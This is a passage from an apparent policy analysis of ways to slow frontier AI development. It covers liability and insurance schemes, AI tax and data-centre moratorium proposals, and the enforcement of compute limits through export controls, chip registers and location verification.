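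Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI. He argues that a cap on liability makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but that it leaves the public bearing the extreme risks a developer should have to consider. With nuclear power, other rules can make up for the weaker deterrent because regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe.

### What insurers cover

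Insurers cover AI's ordinary mistakes more readily than its catastrophes. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, which writes the industry's policy forms, to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Specialists sell separate AI cover. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began covering companies against costly errors by their chatbots. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, which is 0.003 percent of the losses from a $10 trillion catastrophe. One of the newspaper's sources put OpenAI's cover much lower.

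Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, doesn't expect the market to fill the gap by itself, so he proposes a narrow insurance mandate for catastrophic risks. It would push the few major developers towards a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers themselves. The mandate would bar pure captives, which are insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself. Members of a mutual would have a reason to watch each other because they would pay for each other's accidents, much as reactor operators do. Trout's employer could benefit from more demand for AI insurance, although he says it didn't fund the research.

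### Current bills

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, comes close to the first part of Weil's scheme. It would make a developer that has used more than 10^26 operations in a training run strictly liable if its models kill 100 people, injure 500, significantly disrupt critical infrastructure or destroy more than $1 billion of property. It covers development and training as well as release, so an accident during an internal test could trigger liability. It sets no cap on compensation and voids contracts that shift the cost to customers.

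The model bill does not require insurance or provide for near-miss damages. It would therefore work best for disasters large enough to reach its thresholds but small enough for the developer to pay for. A trillion-dollar company would pay for almost all of the harm from a $20 billion disaster, but the victims of a $10 trillion disaster would bear most of the losses themselves.

An Illinois bill would do nearly the opposite for disasters of about the same size. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*, SB 3444 would shield a developer from liability for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The developer would only have to publish its safety plans and avoid acting intentionally or recklessly, so a careless company would not be liable. OpenAI supported the bill. Anthropic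 opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed a bill requiring audits. The state Senate had until 15 May 2026 to vote on SB 3444. In July, Illinois adopted a different measure, the audit law SB 315.

Other state measures mostly address everyday injuries. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* notes that it doesn't create strict liability. New Jersey's A5607 would apply strict product liability to chatbots that injure their users. The bill was in the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 10 November, according to Legal 500's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots As Products* (2026). Rhode Island's S0358 would apply a standard close to strict liability. It was pending in a Senate committee when AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for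 AI Liability* described it in 2025.

U.S. Senators Hawley and Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let people sue over AI systems as they do over defective products, including under strict liability, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) did not list it among enacted laws in August. Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would also allow negligence and strict liability claims. She had not formally introduced it when Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) appeared that month.

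The attack on Hugging Face gave the idea new support. On 30 September several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. A week later Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Hugging Face was a third party in the test that went wrong, not a customer of OpenAI.

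Another federal draft, Obernolte and Trahan's wider AI package, would override for three years state laws on how developers build models, but not general laws such as those on consumer protection, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). It might override a state version of the model bill, since that bill applies to training.

### Causation, delay and innovation

Even under strict liability, a victim has to prove that a particular model caused the harm. That could be very hard if, say, terrorists combined advice from several models with published research. The model bill lets victims recover the full amount from any frontier developer whose work contributed, and leaves the developers to divide the cost among themselves. This helps when several companies worked on the same model in turn, but not when nobody can tell which model the terrorists used.

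Liability doesn't reach some of the harms a developer contributes to. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that hurts people. No court would hold Meta responsible. This is a serious gap for anyone using liability to slow AI, because a developer never pays for the pressure its progress puts on competitors.

Lawsuits are also slow. The Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, but the Supreme Court didn't settle the punitive damages until 2008, when it set them at about a tenth of the jury's award. A frontier developer could release dozens of models in that time. Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* that the payments may be trivial for such large companies, so he also wants executives to be personally liable. Weil replies that companies respond to the liability they expect, and that a statute can create that expectation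 before the first accident.

The usual economic objection is that a developer would pay for all of a model's harms but receive only part of its benefits. Suppose a model brings society $50 billion of benefits and $10 billion of expected harm, and the developer earns $5 billion from it. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would abandon the model, although society would have gained $40 billion. Weil proposes subsidising the benefits directly instead of letting companies impose risks without paying for them. That works in principle, but Congress would have to identify and pay for benefits that are about as hard to measure as the risks.

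Ketan Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the proposal to license companies, argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence takes better account of benefits to others, and he prefers it to strict liability for this reason. When a model behaves like a human criminal, he would let a victim take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. Victims would then have less need to prove what happened inside a closed company.

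He also warns that any threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Strict liability might reduce this problem for ordinary compensation, since the developer pays whether or not it knew of the danger. But near-miss damages would make the problem worse. An internal memo estimating a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe would be the best evidence for a $2 billion award, so a prudent lawyer would advise the developer not to put such estimates in writing.

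### How much development would slow

A developer can often reduce its liability without slowing its research. It can block dangerous requests, screen customers or release a weaker version of a model. It can also keep its riskiest model inside the company, where the model can hurt fewer outsiders and still help build the next one. Liability would therefore probably delay releases more than training. Product liability is the form that constrains research least, and Ramakrishnan lists internal deployment among the activities it doesn't fit.

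Liability might also move money towards safety. If a developer permanently shifted a tenth of its training compute to safety research, it would make up the loss in about 24 days at the current growth rate of 5× a year, so the shift would cause a one-off delay of that length.

A lasting slowdown requires a developer to add time to every development cycle. Suppose adding a month of safety work to each six-month cycle would halve the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe and cost the developer $2 billion a year in lost sales. The work would prevent $5 billion of expected harm a year but reduce the developer's expected liability by only $500 million, so ordinary strict liability would not give it enough reason to do the work. A developer liable for the full harm would do it, and its pace would fall by a seventh.

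Compulsory insurance could slow development much more if insurers were unwilling to sell it. Suppose the law required a separate one-year, $5 billion policy for every frontier training run, and insurers offered only $20 billion of cover in total. They could insure four runs a year, compared with the 30 to 120 that the industry might otherwise complete. The shortage would matter far more than the price, because at a 0.1 percent risk of a full payout, a fair premium would be $5 million, and OpenAI could easily afford ten times that.

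The slowdown would disappear if the richest developers could insure themselves, as Weil's proposal allows. A company worth $1 trillion could set aside $5 billion and keep training models, though a start-up could not. To slow the frontier, a legislature would have to require more cover than even the leading developers could fund themselves, or forbid self-insurance. Insurance would then work much like a training permit, and the pace of progress would depend on how much risk insurers would accept. If Congress later wanted faster progress, it could cap liability and have the government provide the missing cover, as it did for nuclear reactors in 1957.

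## Taxes on compute and limits on data centres

Governments could act directly on compute by taxing it or limiting the data centres that house it, whereas a shortage of insurance would slow frontier training only as a side effect. American lawmakers proposed several AI taxes in 2026, nearly all to raise money. That year, Texas and dozens of towns restricted data centres, mostly because of worries about electricity, water and noise.

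### Taxes to raise money

The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, which Representative Greg Casar introduced in the U.S. Congress in August 2026, would tax tokens, the small units of text in which AI companies meter their sales. According to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk, the rates start at 2 percent on tokens and 3 percent on transactions, and rise once a broad measure of unemployment passes 5 percent. In an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, Casar explained that companies would pay on their tokens or their revenue, whichever is higher, because he expects them to try redefining the token. Casar's office says a company that runs an open-weight model to cut its staff costs would pay the tax itself. The tax would fund jobs in fields such as housing and childcare. Casar wrote in The American Prospect that it should also "slow down job loss", which is a different aim from slowing frontier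 research.

*Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* (Leddy) describes several other tax proposals. Senator Ron Wyden would tax the gross receipts of data-centre operators and stop them from deducting the full cost of new equipment in its first year. Representative Andrea Salinas would charge data centres above 1 megawatt an extra cent per kilowatt-hour, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), Virginia has already approved what appears to be the first American tax on data centres' electricity use. Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public investment fund.

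These taxes would barely affect training. Casar's tax applies to sales, so a developer would apparently pay nothing on the compute it uses to train models or run its own experiments. If customers bought fewer tokens, the developer could move the idle chips to training. Salinas's tax would cover training, but a data centre drawing a gigawatt all year would owe about $88 million, and a site of that size costs tens of billions to build.

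### Taxes to slow development

Proposals for taxes that would slow AI are less developed, and none is a bill. The economist Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate, has called a compute tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation" (quoted in Albrecht, *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*). *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) mentions a tax on the number of operations each company uses. The blogger thezvi, in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, prefers to tax only training runs, at a rate that rises with their size.

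A government could also try to tax risk directly, by charging each developer for the expected harm from its models. In the earlier liability example, the developer of a model with a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing $10 trillion of harm would owe $10 billion a year. But an official who put the chance at 0.01 percent would charge $1 billion, and one who put it at 1 percent would charge $100 billion, more than twice OpenAI's annual revenue. Faivre and Cen consider such risks inherently speculative and hard to quantify in advance.

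A comment on *Data Taxation*, a proposal to tax training data, raises another difficulty with a flat charge per unit of compute. The first company to reach a new level of capability adds somewhat more risk than those that reach it later, so under a flat charge the leader pays too little. A carbon tax avoids this problem because a thousand motorists do about a thousand times as much harm as one. A levy that charged the leader more would give every developer a reason to let another go first, which might slow the frontier.

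Taxes have practical advantages over most of the designs discussed so far. Faivre and Cen point out that the Senate can pass them by a simple majority through the budget process, and that tax authorities already know how to audit companies and collect money.

### The arithmetic of a tax

Suppose that doubling the price of compute halves the amount developers buy. A 100 percent tax would then halve their compute. But if their compute keeps growing 5× a year, it doubles again in about five months (ln 2/ln 5 of a year). Developers would stay about five months behind their untaxed path, so the tax would cause only a one-off delay.

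To slow the growth itself, the tax has to keep rising. Cutting growth from 5× to 2.5× a year requires the price including tax to double every year relative to the untaxed price. In the table, the untaxed price and the amount of compute both start at 1.

| Years after adoption | Tax rate | Price including tax | Compute without the tax | Compute with the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.3 | 5 | 2.5 |
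| 2 | 300% | 1.8 | 25 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 700% | 2.4 | 125 | 16 |
| 4 | 1,500% | 3.2 | 625 | 39 |

Chips' performance per dollar improves about 1.5× a year, so the price a developer pays per operation rises by a third each year, much more slowly than the tax rate. Even so, a legislature would have to accept a 1,500 percent tax by the fourth year. The tax would slow progress by about 26 percent if algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year, or 18 percent if it grows 10×.

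The results depend on how strongly developers respond to price, and the assumption that demand falls in exact proportion is only a convenient one. If a price increase by a factor *m* reduces demand by a factor *m^ε*, then ε is the elasticity of demand, which is 1 in the example. The price including tax must then rise each year, relative to its untaxed path, by a factor of

(5/2.5)^(1/ε).

With an elasticity of 0.5, a one-time 100 percent tax causes a delay of less than three months, and prices would have to quadruple every year to halve the growth rate. With an elasticity of 2, the same tax causes a ten-month delay, and prices would have to rise 41 percent a year to halve the growth rate.

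The nearest estimate, from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), puts the short-run price elasticity of demand among customers who buy tokens just above 1. Part of that response may be customers switching to a cheaper model, which a tax on all models wouldn't encourage. Developers racing one another for the lead may also care less about price than their customers do. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (felipecalerof) lists the elasticity of demand for hardware among the questions that are hard to answer with confidence.

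The calculation also assumes that buyers pay the whole tax. Nvidia earns a large margin on its chips and could lower its prices to keep selling them. If it cut prices enough that buyers paid only 50 percent more under a 100 percent tax, the delay would shrink from five months to three.

### The tax beside the spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. Not all of it is for AI. If it were, and a 100 percent tax doubled prices and halved the quantity bought, the companies would still spend $725 billion, but about $360 billion of it would go to the government.

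Salinas's tax would bring in revenue equal to 0.24 percent of the $725 billion. If it raised the price of compute by the same percentage, compute growing 5× a year would make up the lost compute in about half a day. With a 2 percent tax, the starting rate on tokens in Casar's bill, that would take four or five days, even if the tax applied to all compute.

Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* argues that a tax can't be good at both raising revenue and slowing AI, since sharply reducing AI use also shrinks the tax base. That conflict is milder if the elasticity of demand for compute is close to 1, because the 100 percent tax would halve compute use and still collect half of what companies spent before the tax. With an elasticity of 2, it would collect only a quarter.

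### A tax that rises with the size of the run

A tax schedule like the one thezvi suggests could slow growth without a yearly vote to raise the rate. If the tax rose with the square of a training run's compute, it might be $1 billion for a run of 10^27 operations, $4 billion for one twice as large, and $100 billion for one ten times as large. Once the tax makes up most of the cost of a run, a developer that quadruples its budget can only double its compute. Training budgets have grown about 3.5× a year, so compute would grow by the square root of that, or 1.9× a year. With efficiency growing 3× a year, progress would be about 36 percent slower for as long as the law lasted.

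A developer could avoid much of this tax by splitting its work into smaller runs, or by spending more on experiments. felipecalerof would therefore restrict each company's total research compute. He puts this total at about ten times the compute of the company's final training runs, though that figure rests mainly on one estimate for one company. He proposes a hard annual cap, a progressive tax on compute use just below the cap, and no tax on small users. Officials would adjust the cap and the tax rate as new evidence about the risks came in, and a company could earn a higher cap by submitting an approved safety case. A separate cap on single training runs would serve as a backstop.

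His plan is harder to enforce than a tax on large runs, because a company could disguise research as work for customers or split into several companies. He also accepts that caps on each company would mainly hold back the leaders while others caught up.

### Prices and quantities

The economist Martin Weitzman compared taxes with caps in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A tax sets the price and lets companies decide how much to buy, while a cap sets the quantity. A regulator that knew exactly what compute was worth to developers could get the same result with either. If it guesses wrong, companies will buy more or less compute under a tax than it intended. A cap still holds the quantity, but may cost far more or far less than the regulator expected.

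Weitzman showed that the better choice depends on two slopes. Let *c* be how quickly the cost of giving up one more unit rises as companies cut back, and *b* how quickly the harm from one more unit rises as they expand. If σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about costs, the advantage of a tax over a cap is approximately

σ²(c − b)/(2c²).

A tax is better if *c* is larger than *b*, and a cap is better if the harm rises more steeply than the cost.

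Suppose officials set a tax that they expect to keep the largest training run at 10^27 operations, but developers value compute more than expected and train at 2 × 10^27. The mistake is tolerable if harm rises steadily with compute, but if a catastrophe becomes possible at 1.5 × 10^27, the tax has failed, whereas a cap at 10^27 would have worked. For the same reason, felipecalerof recommends caps for catastrophic risks and taxes for problems such as unemployment, which should grow more smoothly.

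But nobody knows where the steep part begins, which weakens the argument for a cap. If officials believe only that the danger starts somewhere between 10^27 and 10^29 operations, and that every doubling in that range is equally likely to cross the line, each doubling has about a 15 percent chance of doing so. Exceeding the target by a factor of two then adds 15 percent of a catastrophe's harm on average, so expected harm rises gradually instead of suddenly. A modest tax would still be inadequate. If a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, a 15 percent chance of one is an expected loss of $1.5 trillion, and a tax that charged a developer that much for doubling its largest run would in practice be a ban.

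### The Texas pause

Limits on data centres are a crude form of quantity control, and Texas tried one in 2026. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data centre waiting for a connection and to approve none until the audit was finished. The queue held requests for 474 gigawatts, about 90 percent of them from data centres, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026). In September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres.

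The pause on environmental permits lasted eight weeks. In November Abbott's office told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how the projects would affect communities, and the agency resumed its reviews. ERCOT plans to report its findings on 10 December, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The first permit after the pause appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project. By then Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to halt data-centre approvals until the legislature passes stricter laws.

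The pause probably prevented much less construction than the size of the queue suggests. The queue's 474 gigawatts are more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met, and the state's chief utility regulator said in June that much of this load would never arrive, according to Kern (2026) in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*. Some developers had requested connections at several sites for a single project. The grid order also exempted data centres that generate their own power and those in parts of the state outside ERCOT's network (Jacobs, *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*). Kern finds that the projects being built tend to have their own power and a customer already. Six of the eight buildings at the Stargate site in Abilene, which OpenAI uses, had been delivered by September.

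### Local votes and the federal bill

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* counts 43 out of 44. Some measures ban data centres outright, while others last only 180 days or require public approval for each project. A Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

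The most common type of local limit on data centres in the Midwest caps a site at about 25 megawatts. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that is enough to run 18,000 Nvidia H100s. In 100 days, they could perform about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is three times the training compute of GPT-4 but well below that of today's frontier models. The limit would therefore rule out a modern frontier site in a town that adopts it, though a developer could still build one elsewhere.

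A federal moratorium would apply to every site in the United States. Sanders announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act in March with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who introduced the House version in June with nine co-sponsors. The bill would stop the construction and expansion of any facility that exceeds 20 megawatts or is used for large-scale AI development, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that require government review of AI products before deployment, protect workers and electricity customers, and give communities a say over new sites.

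The Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance, and most members of both parties had rejected a moratorium. Support has since grown. In mid-November, leading and newly elected House Democrats called for a national moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

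### When training would slow

Local limits reduce total compute only if developers can't find another site. While the supply of chips is the main constraint, developers who can't install chips in Ohio will install them in another state. If power and land become the main constraint, each lost site matters more. National Law Review reports that data centres with approvals and power are becoming more valuable, which is an early sign of this shift. Higher rents would work like a small tax on compute, except that the owners of existing data centres would collect the money.

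Any effect of data centre limits on AI training would take years to appear. A ban in Sunbury, Ohio, blocked a $2 billion Amazon data centre, but Amazon hadn't planned to start building until 2028. If construction takes two years, the ban removes no compute before about 2030. State laws also often protect projects that are already approved.

A federal moratorium would work sooner if it stopped construction at half-built sites. If it let those sites finish, the country's computing power would keep growing for about two years. Companies could also fit newer chips into old buildings, unless the law treated that as a prohibited upgrade. Frontier developers could also outbid other users for existing compute. A developer that used a tenth of the country's AI compute could increase its compute 5× in a year by acquiring half of the total, though at most two developers could do this.

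### Ordinary users and foreign sites

That possibility supports one of the main objections to a moratorium, that it hurts ordinary users of compute before it slows frontier AI progress. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warns that a moratorium would limit services such as online banking and telehealth and raise costs for small businesses. felipecalerof objects that it restricts the use of existing AI as much as research into new models, and penalises scientific systems like AlphaFold that pose little risk.

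A compute tax has a similar problem. The economist Pascual Restrepo has warned that it would slow drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, according to PYMNTS. Legislators could largely solve this by taxing only very large training runs or research budgets. A moratorium is harder to narrow, because the same data centre can train a frontier model one month and serve hospitals the next. Its supporters can reply that existing data centres would keep running, so users would keep today's services and lose only future growth.

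The other common objection is that developers would move abroad. ITIF, a think tank that generally opposes technology taxes, predicts in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) that a compute tax would drive investment out of the United States. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute predicts the same of blocking data centres, and Senator John Fetterman refused to "help hand the lead in AI to China". Moving would take time, because a large data centre takes about two years to build abroad too. But the pace of frontier AI hardly changes if the same company trains the same model in another country.

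Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, would avoid the problem by taxing tokens where customers buy them, wherever the servers are. This protects the revenue but leaves training abroad untaxed. Congress could instead tax American developers on their compute worldwide, as it already taxes some of their foreign profits. A company would then have to move its headquarters to escape the tax.

The government can't extend a data-centre moratorium to a company's sites abroad in this way. To slow frontier progress, it would also have to stop foreign sites from getting the chips that American sites could no longer take. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says Congress may restrict exports of AI chips before the current session ends, whatever happens to the moratorium.

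## Detecting and stopping unauthorised training

A permit, a cap or a tax slows only the developers that obey it, unless the government can find the others and stop them. As far as is publicly known, no government has yet policed training runs. The closest existing test of such enforcement is US export controls, which the Commerce Department uses to try to keep advanced AI chips away from Chinese companies.

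### Why frontier training is hard to hide

A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 29,000 H100 chips running for 100 days at 40 percent of peak speed. Including cooling, they draw about 41 megawatts. A run ten times as large takes 290,000 chips and about 400 megawatts, enough for more than 300,000 American homes. Chip suppliers, builders, lenders and the electricity company would all have records of a project that size. Nvidia designs most of the chips and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, so a regulator could begin with the sales records of very few companies.

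These records can show that a company has the means to train a frontier model, but not whether it is doing so, because a data centre training models looks much like one running them for customers.

Unauthorised training will also be harder to spot if algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, because a capability that takes 29,000 chips to train today will take about 1,100 chips and 1.5 megawatts in three years. Developers could also make training harder to spot by spreading it out. If the 29,000 chips were divided among 20 sites, each site would need only 2 megawatts. A regulator would learn little from any single site and would need records that connect all the sites to one developer. Training across distant sites is still less efficient than training at one, but the methods are improving.

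### What each tool can establish

| Tool | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Register of large chip holdings | Who should have which chips, and where | What the chips are doing |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Who rents large amounts of compute, and who owns that customer | What the customer is training |
| Reports of large runs | What honest developers plan | Anything about a run that nobody reports |
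| Inspection | What is in the building that day, and what its logs contain | What happened there earlier, if the logs are missing |
| Protected informants | What a company intends | Proof, without documents to support the account |
| Power to cut off compute | Nothing, but it can stop a run | Whether copies of the model exist elsewhere |

A recent case suggests how much a register could help. In November, Bloomberg reporters found loan documents from a Shanghai data centre that listed the serial number of a restricted Nvidia rack, a 72-chip machine weighing about 1.5 tonnes. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* describes how they entered the number in a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, had made the rack. Gigabyte declined to say who had bought it. A regulator with a register of sales could have looked up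 the first buyer in minutes, though it would still have had to find out how the rack got to Shanghai.

Customer checks depend on truthful answers. *Chinese Firm Founded by Alice Huang Acquired Smuggled Nvidia Chips* (Mohan, 2026) reports that Singapore police announced fraud charges in July against three companies in the Aperia group, whose officers allegedly misled server makers about who would use the equipment. A provider can compare a customer's answers with its ownership, finances and past orders, but usually can't tell what the customer's program is for without looking at the customer's data.

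An informant can reveal the purpose of a training run, which is missing from all of these records. A frontier run involves dozens or hundreds of people, and the state whistleblower laws protect only some of them. Congress could also offer informants a share of a frontier developer's fine. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects in large cases, and a similar share here could be worth more than an engineer's salary.

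Cutting off compute is simplest when the developer rents it, since the cloud provider can suspend an account within minutes. When the developer owns the data centre, officials need an order against the developer itself. They could order the electricity company to disconnect the site, but that would also cut off everyone who uses the developer's existing models.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that began as part of a Chinese gaming business. Internal documents reviewed by Reuters record $13.3 billion of contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware in 2024 and 2025, some with a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts* notes that the documents do not show that any hardware reached China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

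The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, opened an investigation in 2024. An official visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre that September and was concerned to find Nvidia equipment still in boxes, according to a New York Times account relayed by Tayyar's *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*. Officials suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but the visit produced no conclusive evidence.

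In May 2025 BIS asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. BIS agents inspected the company that month with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. On 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection, Commerce put Megaspeed on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell it American technology. When the two departments described the case a week earlier, they had announced no charges against the company, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

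At Anthropic's rate of a training run every month or two, a developer could finish 8 to 17 runs in those 17 months. Prosecutors have good reason to be slow, because they must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. Commerce had less excuse, since it could list the company for presenting a "significant risk" of diversion. The New York Times reported that Commerce agents had investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, according to Lau and colleagues.

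The listing came after a scandal over a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive. It was Commerce's first addition to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Publicity seems to have influenced the timing more than evidence did. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that Senator Pete Ricketts had proposed a bill that would force a listing decision within 30 days. Such a deadline would matter even more for a training run. A listing also restricts only what a company can obtain afterwards, so it would not stop a run on chips the company already had.

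### Staff, penalties and permissions

The Commerce and Justice departments say they have charged 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. Commerce also claims an 18-fold rise in export penalties compared with the Biden administration. These figures measure enforcement activity, and nobody knows how many smuggled chips went undetected.

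The maximum penalties for violating export controls are severe. A wilful violation can bring 20 years in prison, and a civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction. For an illegal $1 billion sale, that would be $2 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation of California's SB 53. Detection is weaker. BIS had roughly 600 employees in 2024 and was also responsible for every other sensitive commercial export. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls BIS's resources "extremely constrained".

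Better detection would not help if the government chose to allow the sales. Licensing records released by a House committee chairman in November show that by May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. If each performed like an H100, they could carry out 3 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, more than any cap discussed above would allow. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since halted its shipments of the model concerned. A permit system could fail in the same way, by approving training runs that its inspectors could have stopped.

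### The rule on rented chips

For years Chinese companies could not legally buy the best American chips but could apparently rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. The US Commerce Department closed most of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of compute to a company based in China or another restricted country. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share workloads, and that an operator may need permission if it starts serving such a customer later.

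The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of peak speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s. On the earlier assumptions, 750 chips could perform 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, about an eighth of the number used to train GPT-4, so the rule applies far below the frontier. A domestic regulator could use the same unit, because a cloud provider always knows how many chips a customer rents but may not know how many operations the customer has used to train one model.

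BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers and who ultimately owns them. If the data centre won't provide the information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before shipping anything. Operators that already serve restricted customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use, so an operator still needs some idea of what its customer is doing.

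Commerce's authority to make the rule is uncertain. The department had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and had supported a bill to give it the authority it lacked. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Commerce now says its 2023 rules already covered such rentals. Congress could prevent the same dispute over a training regulator's authority by explicitly covering rented compute in the statute.

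### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act would have the US Commerce Department require a way to verify that exported AI chips have not gone to a prohibited destination. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to put the Act in the annual defence bill. Neither the Act nor the defence bill has become law yet.

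The method that has attracted most attention sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so if the reply takes *t* seconds, the chip can be no further away than

*d* = 200,000 × *t* / 2 kilometres.

If a chip replies within 4 milliseconds, it is within 400 kilometres of the server that sent the signal. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy. In that case, someone has to check the chip's location in person.

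The Semiconductor Industry Association, an industry group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has never confirmed this, but its own product weakens the association's objection. On 30 November it announced that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers prove to Commerce where their chips are. The software already covers more than 100,000 processors, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*. That is about a third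 of the number needed for one run of 10^27 operations. Nvidia has not announced a start date and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, has disclosed no penalty for customers that refuse.

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviews the options. It favours timed signals backed by physical inspections, and calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". It expects the system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that the shortcomings have received too little attention. It also recommends making one body responsible for keeping a list of where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner. Location checks have little value without such a list.

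The bill would let Commerce accept periodic audits instead of timed signals. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, argues that inspections should instead be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections can be. This seems right, and Commerce could require such inspections without a change to the bill. Rehman also objects to the deadline, which gives Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

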